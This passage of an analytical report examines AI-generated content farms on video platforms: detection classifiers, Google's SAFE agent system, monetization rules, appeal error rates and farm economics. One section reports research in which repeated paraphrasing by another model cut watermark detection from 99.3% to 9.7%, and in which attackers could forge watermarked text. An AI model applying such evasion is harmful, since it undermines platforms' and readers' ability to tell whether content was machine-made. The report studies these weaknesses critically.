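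An unusually large share of the test channels also seems to have broken the rules. Suppose both rows describe the same test set for sex and nudity, and that it included 1,000 acceptable channels. The system would have approved 950 of these and, with a precision of 88%, about 130 channels that broke the rules. Those 130 were among the 32% of violating channels that the system failed to catch, so the set must have included at least 400 violating channels, or about 29% of the total.

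Such a high share raises the precision of automatic action. By the same reasoning, the system must have acted wrongly against at least 14 of the 1,000 acceptable channels, a false positive rate of about 1.4%. If only 2% of channels broke the rules, as on the imaginary platform in the opening section, the same classifier's precision would be at most 49%. An account-relatedness detector can prevent such low precision by selecting groups in which violations are common, which makes each of the classifier's flags more likely to be right. Grouping accounts also gives the platform more evidence about each operator.

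### Three versions of the results

Google has published three versions of the paper's abstract under the same title, and they differ on how far the system has progressed. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system already in use at "a major Online Video Platform". Mathur and colleagues say their results come from test data. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) report an evaluation on a representative dataset.

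| | Version describing deployment | Version describing test data | Version describing an evaluation dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 50,000 clusters with 130,000 channels terminated in six months | No totals | 16,250 candidate channels a week |
| Accuracy | "High-precision" analysis, with no figure | Precision and recall by category; fewer than 1% of decisions overturned | False positive rate below 0.05% |
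| Human work saved | About 83 review hours; 50% fewer human reviews | Content reviews completed in 50% less time | More than 1,100 review hours a week; 74% of cases routed automatically |

No version names the platform. The authors work at Google, which owns YouTube, but that alone does not show where the system runs.

The deployment figures are the most impressive, but they imply an average of only 2.6 channels per cluster. Either most of the farms the system caught were small, or it detected only parts of larger ones. A few clusters could be very big, but the platform could learn little more from a typical cluster of two or three channels than from a single channel.

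The estimates of time saved are hard to reconcile. If the 83 hours covered all six months, they would come to about two seconds per terminated channel, so they probably refer to a shorter period, which the abstract doesn't specify.

The accuracy figures also seem to measure different things. A false positive rate below 0.05% would mean at most eight mistakes among 16,250 candidate channels, even if all of them were legitimate. The table seems to imply a rate of at least 1.4% for sex and nudity, which is about 30 times higher. Both could be correct if the lower figure describes the whole system, which also requires a channel to belong to a suspicious cluster, and the higher one describes only the classifier.

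None of the versions estimates what share of all farms the system finds. If the account-relatedness detector never links a farm's accounts, the farm will not appear among the 16,250 candidates, so the system could have almost no false positives and still miss most farms. Shared devices would also be less useful for linking the accounts of an operator like the start-up Doublespeed, which ran them from more than 1,000 phones.

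### SAFE and the synthetic gap

Google researchers have also proposed the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), a system to investigate suspicious clusters that existing classifiers handle badly. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes SAFE and defines the synthetic gap as the time between the appearance of a new generative attack and the deployment of a countermeasure.

During that time, someone has to notice the new pattern, work out which accounts are involved and decide whether they break a rule. Engineers then need examples to train a classifier, which they have to test and deploy. LoRA can shorten the training, but it can't help with a pattern nobody has noticed. SAFE is meant to speed up the investigation.

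SAFE divides this work among four AI agents. The root agent receives a group of channels, assigns tasks to the other three, checks their findings and reaches a verdict. The content agent looks for repeated scripts and other signs of mass production. It uses two language models. One is trained on known violations, and the other has seen only a few examples and looks for videos that break the "spirit" of a policy. The content agent can also flag abuses that the written rules don't yet cover.

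The behaviour agent examines when and how the channels operate. It might report that every channel uses the same operating system version and uploads within the same five seconds. The cluster agent maps known connections between channels and searches for hidden ones, so that the investigation covers the whole network.

A farm could avoid some of these clues, for example by staggering its uploads. But the verdict draws on several kinds of evidence, and an operator who hides one connection may overlook another. However, the agents' findings may not be independent. If a marketing agency uploads videos for 30 unrelated clients from the same computers, the behaviour agent and the cluster agent could both wrongly label the accounts a farm for that reason.

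There is no public evidence of how well SAFE works. The researchers plan to measure several things, including how often it agrees with human analysts, how many unnoticed trends it finds and how much time it saves. An abstract by Jalali, Wang and colleagues (2026) refers to early deployment results that show faster investigations, but it gives no numbers. Agreement with analysts would also be an incomplete test, since SAFE could score well by repeating their mistakes.

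Some reports have linked SAFE to Google's September 2026 update against search spam. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, points out that the SAFE paper dates from May and never mentions Google Search.

### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

All the methods so far try to catch farms that do not cooperate. AI output is much easier to recognise if the makers of AI tools cooperate by watermarking it. Tewari (2025) explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that a watermark deliberately keeps AI output distinct from human work, which it could otherwise come to resemble ever more closely.

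One kind of text watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the model favour green ones. If half of all words are green at each step, a 200-word human text would contain about 100 green words, and rarely more than 120. A watermarked text might contain 140. A reader would notice nothing, but anyone with the key could count the green words and be almost certain the text was watermarked.

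Rewording a text can hide its watermark from a detector. Sadasivan and colleagues had another AI model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens (words or word fragments). The detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. They also showed that an attacker could learn enough about a watermark to write text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the watermarked model.

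A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file. It can list the camera or AI tool that made the file and any later edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Schnell points out that it does not prove the history is true or complete.

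The absence of a watermark or provenance record is weak evidence that a video isn't AI-generated. Suppose 30% of a platform's videos are AI-generated and 40% of those carry at least one of the two. About 20% of the videos with neither would still be AI-generated. Videos from the farms that a platform most wants to catch are probably over-represented in that 20%. Mathur and colleagues say that malicious operators often use open-source models that add no watermark, or strip the provenance data from their files. They plan to add C2PA records and SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to S-CTS as extra evidence rather than rely on them alone.

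Even a perfect watermark would not show that one operator had made a thousand videos, or that any of them broke a rule.

Platforms also ask creators to label AI content themselves, which works only if creators have a reason to be honest. Stanusch and colleagues found that 55% of the AI content they studied was unlabelled. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model the decision to disclose mathematically. In their model, viewers value AI-labelled content less, but creators who hide AI use risk a penalty and a loss of trust if the platform finds out.

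For example, suppose a label would cost a creator 20% of a video's income, and getting caught without one would cost 60%. The creator earns more on average by hiding the use of AI if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. A farm may find it easier to take this risk than an established creator, because it can replace an account that loses its audience's trust. Wu and colleagues do not model this difference, since each of their creators makes only one item. They find that a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. As AI improves, the platform's best policy in the model shifts from strict enforcement to partial checks, and eventually to no checks.

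Some governments now require labels on AI-generated content. Since September 2025, China has required AI services to add visible labels and hidden metadata to their output, and platforms to check uploads for the metadata. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of generative tools to mark their output in a form that software can read. Since August 2026, it has also required people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for clearly artistic or satirical works.

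These laws should lead more ordinary creators and toolmakers to mark AI content. They have less effect on an anonymous operator who runs an open-source model on a private computer. If nearly all honest creators labelled their AI videos, an unlabelled AI video would be more suspicious, but the platform would still need another way to recognise that AI had made it.

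## When does a content farm stop paying?

A platform can make a farm unprofitable without finding every account. The farm loses money if its accounts are removed, on average, before they earn back their costs. The platform can therefore remove accounts sooner, or delay and reduce their payments.

### The break-even day

Suppose an operator opens one account. Let a be the cost of the account, k the number of posts a day, c the cost of each post and r the income per post once payment starts. The account earns nothing for the first m days. (In the opening section's formula, m meant income per view.) After T days, the operator has spent a + k·c·T and, if T is greater than m, has earned k·r·(T − m). The two are equal on the break-even day:

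$$T^*=\frac{a+k\,r\,m}{k\,(r-c)}.$$

If r is no higher than c, that day never comes.

In an invented example, an operator buys an account for $20, publishes ten posts a day at a cost of $0.50 each, and has to wait 30 days before posts start earning $1.50 each. By day 30, the operator has spent $170 and earned nothing. The account then makes a profit of $10 a day, so it breaks even 17 days later, on day 47.

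| Change from the starting case | Break-even day |
|---|---:|
| None | 47 |
| Cost per post falls to $0.10 | 34 |
| Wait doubles to 60 days | 92 |
| Income per post halves to $0.75 | 98 |
| Cost falls to $0.10 and wait doubles | 66 |
| Cost falls to $0.10 and income halves | 38 |

Doubling the wait for payment more than cancels out a fivefold fall in the cost of content. Even with free content, an account wouldn't break even until day 31, because it can't do so before payment starts.

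In the starting case, halving the income cuts the profit on each post from $1.00 to $0.25. When posts cost only $0.10, the farm still makes $0.65 on each one after the cut, and it breaks even sooner than it originally did. As generation gets cheaper, a platform has to cut payments almost to zero to delay the break-even day by much.

### A farm with many accounts

The break-even day matters only if accounts might be lost before then. In the TikTok study, about 9% of accounts were lost each month. At that rate, roughly 87% would reach day 47 and 75% would reach day 92, so neither break-even day would worry an operator much.

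If the platform removes half of the remaining accounts every 30 days, the average account lasts 43 days. That is less than 47, but the farm still makes money because half of its accounts survive until payment starts and then earn $15 a day for another 43 days on average. The farm earns about $325 for each account it opens and spends about $236.

If the wait doubles, only a quarter of the accounts are paid. Income falls to about $162 per account, and the farm loses money. Cutting the cost of a post to $0.10 would make it profitable again, since each account would then cost only about $63. But every further 30 days of waiting halves the income, and cheaper generation can't reduce the $20 cost of the account itself. With a wait of more than about five months, this farm would lose money even if its videos were free to make. Delay is therefore a much stronger defence when the platform also removes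 many accounts during the wait.

An operator can avoid the wait by buying an account that already earns money, like those sold on the Brazilian marketplace for TikTok accounts. In the starting case, the operator could pay up to $470 for one and still break even by day 47.

### What a video costs

In late 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that highly rated video generators cost between $0.08 and $0.40 per second of video. A five-second clip from the cheapest cost $0.40, and an eight-second clip from Google's Veo 3 cost $3.20. The researchers estimated that 10,289 of the TikTok videos in their study had cost between $8,100 and $25,800 to generate, or roughly $0.80 to $2.50 each. Their estimates of the total for each account ranged from $1 to $1,237.

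These figures come from list prices rather than operators' bills. Some tools were free at the time, which would make the true cost lower, but the estimates also leave out the cost of clips that operators generated and threw away.

Some more recent prices are lower. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video, reports that one service charges between $0.072 and $1.50 for a clip of five to eight seconds. The paper also estimates that renting the hardware to make an eight-second clip with Seedance 1.5, a mid-range model, costs between $0.30 and $1.20. A seven-cent clip probably comes from a much lighter model or from a company selling at a loss.

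Some creators have stopped using video generators. Zou and Xu describe a method that spread after the release of the AI model Opus 5.5 in September 2026, in which the model writes a program that draws every frame. Their team, which has made professional short videos for more than ten years, can now produce three to five a day, with one member checking each video. That person's time is then likely to be most of the cost. At wages of $100 a day, for example, four videos would cost $25 each in labour. A farm that skips the checking avoids most of this cost.

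### How many TikTok videos qualified for payment

TikTok's main scheme for sharing advertising revenue with creators is the Creator Rewards Program. To qualify, an account needs more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Each video must be at least a minute long, have at least 1,000 views and be in high definition.

Few of the 354 accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed met these conditions. When monitoring began, 129 had enough followers. Of those, 89 also had enough views, and 62 of those 89 had made at least one video longer than a minute. Only 13% of the videos from all 354 accounts qualified.

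TikTok probably paid for an even smaller share, since it also requires creators to follow its other rules, but the researchers used public figures and could not see payments. If 13% of a farm's posts earn money, each of those must earn about $11.50 for the average post to earn the $1.50 in the example.

The length requirement also raises costs. Most of the videos were five to eight seconds long because the generators produced clips of that length. At the prices above, a minute of footage would cost between $4.80 and $24. Some operators reached a minute more cheaply. In one video, children fall into a hole and a cat rescues them, and after 35 seconds the same story plays again with slightly different images. Many generators return several versions of a clip for one prompt, so the operator could use two versions instead of choosing the better one.

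### What one creator earned

Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a computer science student in the Philippines, makes AI videos about a kitten and its muscular father. He said in a 2025 report by the US broadcaster NPR (Michigan Public, *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*) that he had earned $9,000 from YouTube in his best month, more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he expected to get after graduating. His channel had nearly 500 million views in total.

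Garilao made one or two clips a day, each taking one or two hours. At that rate, he would have made 31 to 62 clips in the month and earned about $145 to $290 per clip before software costs. The income per new clip was probably lower, since his older videos would have kept earning too. He attributed part of that month's income to adding characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular series of AI-generated memes.

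The earnings in NPR's story come from a creator's own account of an exceptional month, and NPR was unlikely to choose an unsuccessful channel. The account shows that a student working a few hours a day can earn a good income from AI videos, but it is weak evidence of what the average farm earns. Larger figures, such as the video-editing company Kapwing's estimate that some channels make over $4 million a year, are calculated by outsiders, not taken from payment records.

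### Farms that earn their money elsewhere

Some farms use a platform to find an audience but earn their money from sales, sponsors or advertising on their own websites, much as email spammers do. A platform can't stop this income by refusing to pay them.

Suppose each post brings in $0.30 from sales of a supplement, starting on the first day, and the platform pays nothing. If a post costs $0.50 to generate, the farm loses $0.20 on each one. If it costs $0.10, the farm makes $0.20 on each and earns back the $20 it spent on the account in ten days. The lower cost of generation is enough to make this farm profitable. Changing the platform's payment rules wouldn't affect it, so the platform would have to reduce the farm's views or remove its accounts.

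Sales usually take longer to start than in the example. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts began without sponsored posts and added them later, possibly once they had enough followers. If sales in the example began after 30 days, the farm would break even on day 55.

Relatively few of the TikTok accounts were visibly earning money this way. Of the 383 the researchers first identified, 12 posted advertisements or sponsored content, including two that promoted health products. Another two promoted only their own products. The largest group was the 38 accounts whose profiles mentioned AI tools or courses, but a link in a profile does not show that anyone bought anything. Engagement fell steeply at the two accounts that turned to supplements, which also suggests that an audience for AI videos may not be worth much to advertisers.

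A farm with its own website can earn money from advertisements on its pages. Zou and Xu note that content farms were choosing topics by the price of advertising more than ten years ago. Such a farm might write about mortgages rather than kittens, because a mortgage lender will pay more for each reader. A social media platform can send the site fewer visitors, but only the company that places the advertisements can stop paying for them. Published figures for advertising income outside the big platforms are often estimates too, like Podnews' calculation for AI podcasts.

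### YouTube's wait before payment

A channel has to join the YouTube Partner Program to earn advertising income on YouTube. YouTube requires 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in the past 12 months or 10 million views of Shorts, its short vertical videos, in the past 90 days. A farm that posts ten Shorts a day would need to average about 11,000 views per video to meet the Shorts requirement.

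YouTube then reviews the channel, which takes about a month according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Partner Program requirements 2026*. A new channel, honest or not, would therefore wait more than 30 days for its first income, even if it went viral in its first week.

YouTube is also making it harder to keep earning from Shorts. Under the new requirements described in Tella's *YouTube Partner Program Requirements in 2026 (and How to Join)*, a channel shares in Shorts revenue only while it has at least 10 million views over the last 90 days. A farm with 20 channels that each get a million views in that time would earn no Shorts revenue, but a single channel with 20 million would qualify. Spreading posts over many accounts makes a farm harder to detect, as the previous section explained, but it could also leave the farm without this revenue.

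### The rules on mass-produced videos

In July 2025, YouTube renamed its policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos. YouTube called the change minor because such videos had never been eligible for payment. Under the policy, a channel could lose its income if its videos seemed to come from a template with little variation. Similar videos were acceptable if the average viewer could clearly tell that their content differed.

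A farm can satisfy that condition by having an AI model vary the plot, which costs almost nothing. In July 2026, YouTube replaced the policy with three categories that depend more on what a video offers its viewers:

| Category | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive content | Videos that seem to come from a template or feel interchangeable | Characters who face the same situation again and again, with the same outcome |
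| Unsatisfying or off-putting content | Emotional manipulation, close imitation of existing formats, and shock for the sake of views | A series about animals in exaggerated distress |
| AI personas related to sensitive topics | AI characters who pose as experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics | An AI "doctor" who recommends remedies |

The new guidance took effect on 16 July, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that "our rules around content monetization have not changed", but the published wording did become broader. The previous version had no category for AI experts and did not mention emotional manipulation. YouTube may already have been refusing to pay for such videos, but a creator could not have learned that from the old policy.

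The new categories are harder to evade by adding variety, but applying them takes more judgement. YouTube allows a series about the same characters if each episode has a distinct story. In one of Garilao's kitten videos, the kitten finds his father stuck in a pool of slime, and in another he rides on a blimp made of pancakes. A reviewer could decide that these are two different stories or the same joke repeated.

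The policy does not depend on whether a creator used AI. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said in an interview covered in Net Influencer's *YouTube's Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* that it applies equally to computer graphics and to videos made without such tools. He also said that how often people or automated systems flag a video does not affect the decision. A farm's rivals therefore can't take away its income just by reporting it repeatedly.

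### What happens to a channel that breaks them

YouTube can suspend payments to a channel that breaks these rules. Halprin said the creator has 21 days to appeal and can apply again after 90 days. In the starting case, posting throughout those 90 days would cost a farm $450, while opening a new account and posting until payment started would cost only $170. YouTube forbids creators to use other channels to get around a suspension and can terminate all of their channels if they do, but it can enforce this only if it detects that the channels belong to the same person.

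YouTube can also withhold unpaid earnings, and it may delay payments by up to 90 days while it investigates. In the model, withholding the last 30 days of a farm's earnings has the same effect as an extra 30 days of waiting, so the break-even day moves from 47 to 92. Unlike a longer wait for every new channel, withholding earnings costs honest creators nothing unless YouTube penalises them by mistake.

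### Payment for AI music

Music services have gone further and made payment depend on whether a song is AI-generated. In December 2026, YouTube announced that songs made entirely by AI would no longer receive a share of subscription income, though they could still earn advertising income. Subscription income goes into a shared pool, so every payment to a farm leaves less for other musicians. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, said that a "huge influx" of low-effort music was taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect had not been significant so far (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'*).

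YouTube identifies AI-generated songs with its own detection technology, creators' disclosures and watermarks. Musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song can still receive subscription income, so a farm has a reason to add a small human contribution or claim that it has. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects the change to raise questions about where YouTube draws the line.

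Spotify pays royalties only on songs with at least 1,000 streams, a rule that does not depend on detecting AI. The company has described it as a defence against AI-generated tracks, according to Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. A farm with 1,000 songs that each get 900 streams would earn nothing from its 900,000 streams. When songs are cheap to generate, even a tiny audience can cover the cost of one, and the rule removes much of that benefit. It also denies royalties to human musicians whose songs fall below the threshold.

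### Did farms leave or change?

The best evidence that farms adapt to payment rules is the TikTok video that told the same story twice to last a minute. There is much less evidence that farms leave because of such rules. Most of the YouTube news channels that DFRLab investigated were still active in March 2026, eight months after YouTube introduced its "inauthentic content" wording. They may have kept earning advertising income, found money elsewhere or hoped to be paid later.

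Constantin reported in June 2026 that YouTube had terminated 16 large channels with a combined 4.7 billion views. Because YouTube removed these channels itself, they don't show that a loss of income would have driven their operators away.

Videos drawn by AI-written programs became popular about two months after YouTube's July 2026 update and within days of the release of Opus 5.5. The release explains the timing better than a change in payment rules does, though the videos could have helped farms avoid looking templated.

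Tidal, another music service, had already stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated songs when it announced in November 2026 that it would ban them. This suggests ending royalties had not solved the problem, although Tidal may have had other reasons for the ban, such as pressure from musicians.

YouTube could investigate this by using its own records to compare channels that narrowly failed a payment review with similar ones that narrowly passed. It could see which stopped posting, changed their videos or reappeared under another name. Farms that moved to another platform would be harder to follow, because YouTube would see only that they had stopped uploading.

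## Why do platforms not simply block more?

Payment rules work slowly, and they miss farms that earn money elsewhere. A platform could remove farms faster by lowering the classifier score at which it acts, but it would then remove more honest channels too. The number of honest channels lost for each extra farm removed depends heavily on how rare farms are.

### Ten million channels

Suppose a platform has 10 million channels and a classifier with a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. These illustrative numbers resemble figures that Google researchers published for S-CTS, but those figures appeared in different versions of the paper and may not describe the same classifier.

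| | 1% are farms | 0.1% are farms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Farms on the platform | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Farms caught | 68,000 | 6,800 |
| Legitimate channels hit | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 93% | 58% |

Precision drops when violations are rarer, as in the opening section's example. If a platform drives most farms away, its precision will therefore fall, even if its classifier works as well as before.

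Now suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. If 1% of channels are farms, the platform catches 22,000 more of them but wrongly flags 44,550 more legitimate channels, about two for each extra farm. Overall precision is still 65%, but only a third of the additional flags are correct. If 0.1% of channels are farms, the platform wrongly flags about 20 more legitimate channels for each extra farm it catches.

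Platforms also check channels more than once. If this platform ran the original classifier every month and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 59,000 legitimate channels at least once in a year. The real total would probably be lower, because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same channels. This also means a creator with an unusual format could win an appeal and then lose the channel again.

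### Creators who never show their faces

People made "faceless" channels, such as narrated explainers and ambient videos, long before generative AI. In June 2026, Constantin reported complaints from their creators that YouTube's recommender now favoured hosts who appear on camera. A face is a poor test of human authorship, because the supplement sellers on TikTok used AI-generated presenters and a person can spend weeks on an animation without appearing in it.

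YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin described worries about the survey's accuracy and about whether Google would use the answers to train its own video models. Shaib and colleagues pointed out that readers sometimes mistake human-written text for slop. Viewers could make the same mistake about a faceless video.

Some cases are less clear. Creator Handbook's *YouTube demonitizes popular animated channels* describes dinosaur and monster animators who lost advertising income and said they had received no clear guidance. Their AI-assisted formats resembled those of slop channels that YouTube had recently removed, so a reviewer who understood exactly how the animators worked could still have refused to pay them.

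These complaints show that some creators believe the rules have hurt them, but not how many are right. A faceless creator whose views fall has the same trouble working out why as a farm operator does. Testing the claim about faces would require comparing similar channels with and without an on-camera host, before and after the change.

The number of terminated channels is also hard to interpret. YouTube terminated about 12 million in 2025, mostly for spam, scams and other deceptive or repetitive content, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. YouTube's support team told critics that the platform had terminated 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone, and that one scammer can have hundreds of channels (Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*).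 The 2025 total is therefore not evidence of a new campaign against slop, or that 12 million people lost their work. Still, if only one termination in 1,000 was a mistake, YouTube wrongly removed 12,000 channels that year.

In November 2025, YouTube reviewed hundreds of terminations that people had complained about on social media. It upheld the "vast majority", overturned a handful and found no faults in its systems, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. This is some evidence that mistakes are rare, since people whose channels were wrongly terminated are probably more likely to complain in public. But YouTube was checking its own decisions and gave no exact figures. Creators also reported that YouTube had rejected appeals within minutes, and had restored some channels after posts about them went viral (Search Engine Journal's *YouTube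 AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored*).

At least one creator lost an appeal that should have succeeded. YouTube removed CherryTube, a six-year-old channel, on 5 November 2025 under its spam and scams policy. The operator got no satisfactory answer from the appeal process and turned to Open Net Korea, a digital rights group. YouTube confirmed that the channel had not broken the policy and restored it on 4 February 2026, according to Open Net Korea's *YouTube Restores Channel Removed for 'Spam and Scams'* (2026).

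### A low overturn rate can hide many errors

Let e be the share of terminations that are wrong, a the share of wrongly terminated creators who appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed. If no farm wins an appeal, then

$$\text{share of terminations overturned}=e\cdot a\cdot s.$$

The overturn rate of under 1% that Mathur and colleagues report for S-CTS is compatible with a much higher error rate. If 5% of terminations are wrong, 30% of the affected creators appeal and half of those win, the platform overturns only 0.75% of its terminations. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* makes the same objection, pointing out that the figure leaves out anyone who never appealed, or who appealed and lost.

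A YouTube creator gets only one appeal per termination and has a year to make it, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses wave of sudden channel bans*. A creator who doesn't know which video caused the termination may waste that appeal defending the wrong video.

The share of *appeals* that succeed is usually much higher, and it can overstate the error rate. In one quarter, creators appealed against the removal of 482,453 videos and YouTube reinstated 72,301, or 15%, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Across all platforms in the EU, users won 30% of 165 million appeals in two years (European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026)). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all decisions is probably lower than these percentages.

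Platforms nevertheless use appeals to measure accuracy. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives the share of decisions that changed on appeal as an indicator for some of its automated tools. The share was 0.26% for a tool that removes allegedly defamatory local reviews. It would be zero if nobody knew how to appeal, even if the tool made many mistakes.

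Independent reviewers disagree with platforms far more often. Appeals Centre Europe is a dispute body that EU users can ask to check a decision against the platform's own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026:

| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
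| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Refusal to remove content | More than 2,100 | 63% |

These users also chose to complain, and probably few of the disputes were about content farms. The figure for suspensions is especially uncertain because platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. If platforms found it easier to supply content when their case was strong, the 35% figure is too low.

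When a platform sends nothing, the centre usually decides for the user by default. Users won 88% of its decisions when those defaults are included, and 59% of the cases it reviewed. YouTube said in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun to send content.

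A platform could measure its errors much better with a random sample. Reviewers could judge 1,000 terminated channels mixed with active ones, without knowing which were which. If they found 50 wrongful terminations, the platform would know its error rate was about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. This estimate would still depend on the reviewers' judgement, but not on who had the time or confidence to appeal.

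### Blocking first and correcting mistakes later

A platform could block more channels and rely on appeals to restore the honest ones. At the lower threshold, with farms making up 0.1% of channels, the example platform would block 58,950 channels. If every owner appealed and each case took half an hour, reviewing the appeals would occupy about 16 people for a year, which a large platform could easily afford.

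The greater difficulty is that a reviewer has to separate honest channels from farms that look much like them, and the creator loses income while waiting. CherryTube was offline for 91 days, and Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to reach a decision. Fstoppers says a successful appeal doesn't bring back the subscribers and views lost while a channel was offline.

These delays can hurt an honest creator more than a farm. An operator who loses one of 20 accounts still has 95% of the business, while an honest creator may have years of work on a single channel. While it investigates, a platform can limit the damage by stopping payments or recommending the channel less instead of terminating it. In Digiday's *YouTube's AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering*, Khrystyian Danylenko, whose channel YouTube terminated in a crackdown on repetitive content, said he understood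 the reasoning but found termination "a bit harsh" when YouTube could have just stopped paying him.

### What honest creators pay to prove themselves

Stricter rules can burden honest creators even if the platform never removes any of them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models people who know how an institution will judge them. Each person changes whatever the classifier measures if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. The institution can anticipate this and set a higher threshold than it would if nobody adapted.

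Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) asked who pays for that higher threshold in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They defined the social burden as the average amount that people who deserve acceptance must spend to get it. If each channel has a score x, the threshold is t and each extra point costs k, the burden is

$$B(t)=\text{average of } k\cdot\max(0,\,t-x)\text{ over honest channels}.$$

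A hypothetical platform scores how human-made a channel seems, from 0 to 100, and pays channels that score at least 50. A creator can gain a point for $10, perhaps by filming the work in progress, and acceptance is worth $200. A farm that starts at 45 will spend $50 to qualify. If the platform raises the threshold to 70, the farm would have to spend $250, so it will give up.

Three honest creators start at 75, 60 and 55. They paid nothing at the old threshold, but at the new one they pay $0, $100 and $150 respectively, an average burden of about $83. The classifier now makes no mistakes, since it accepts all three and rejects the farm, but its false positive rate of zero does not reflect the $250 that honest creators spent to be accepted.

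Generative AI can make the problem worse by helping farms fake evidence of human work. If a point costs the farm only $5, the platform has to raise the threshold to 86 to keep the farm out. The three honest creators would then need to spend $110, $260 and $310, and two of them would give up because acceptance is worth only $200.

Milli and colleagues proved that, in their model, whenever an institution benefits from guarding against strategic behaviour, the social burden also increases. They also showed that the burden can fall more heavily on a group that starts with lower scores or finds it harder to raise them. Faceless creators could be such a group if the platform treats an on-camera host as evidence of human work. Creators who stay anonymous for safety would have to show their faces, which may be a far greater burden than buying a camera.

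In the model, people know exactly where the threshold is. Real creators have to guess, and cautious ones may do more than they need to. Bennett Santora, who mass-produces fictional animal stories from existing footage, complained in a video quoted by Digiday that YouTube might call his videos repetitious even though each told a different story about a different animal. YouTube has said it is working on more specific descriptions of its policies. Clearer rules would save honest creators some wasted effort, but farms would also learn how little they need to change.

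### Platforms also earn money from the farms

Some critics think platforms tolerate slop because it is profitable. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* (2026) argues that a video platform funded by advertising gains from anything people watch, but a subscription music service must protect the shared pool that pays its artists. It notes that Spotify had decided to exclude AI personas from its recommendations, while YouTube mostly acted after slop had found an audience.

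YouTube's later decision to cut fully AI-generated songs off from subscription income, but not from advertising income, partly supports this argument. Hutchinson suggests another motive: YouTube needs good relations with the music industry to remain an important place to promote songs.

Critics also point to a change in how YouTube counts views. Since 24 August 2026, it has counted a view of a long video as soon as playback begins, instead of after roughly 10 to 30 seconds. Mendez (2026) reported in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* that creators feared this would bring more slop. The change makes a misleading thumbnail look more successful in the public count, but it would bring farms more viewers or money only if the recommender or advertisers also relied on that count.

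YouTube describes its intentions differently. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in January 2026 that the company was building on systems that had worked against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content. The 16 large channels it removed around then had about 35 million subscribers, so YouTube was evidently willing to give up some popular slop, though 16 channels are too few to show much about how it treats the rest.

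The argument from advertising also assumes that slop does not drive users away. Suppose recommending more slop makes people watch 2% more but causes an extra 3% of users to leave each year. The platform would earn more for about eight months and less after that. A test lasting a few weeks would show the gain but miss most of the loss. A platform could therefore promote slop against its long-term interest without anyone deciding to do so.

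Some platforms also supply AI video tools. A farm that makes its clips with Veo 3 is a customer of Google, whose subsidiary YouTube may then sell advertising beside the videos. PPC Land reports that Meta paid creators in India and the Philippines for AI-generated content while developing its own generators. Meta replied that it encourages people to make high-quality content with AI, and that it acts against inauthentic engagement "whether they use AI or not". That position is consistent, but Meta also has a reason to define abuse by how an account behaves rather than how much AI material it posts, because a broad ban on AI videos would make its own tools less useful.

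### Pressure from advertisers and campaigners

Advertisers could push platforms to block more, since they don't want their brands beside bizarre or misleading videos. Marketers told Digiday that they welcomed YouTube's "inauthentic content" wording in July 2025, but one, Jeremy Whitt of the agency Hanson Dodge, expected it to have little effect on YouTube's appeal to clients. Most of what marketers spend on sponsored YouTube videos already goes to creators who show their faces and post less often.

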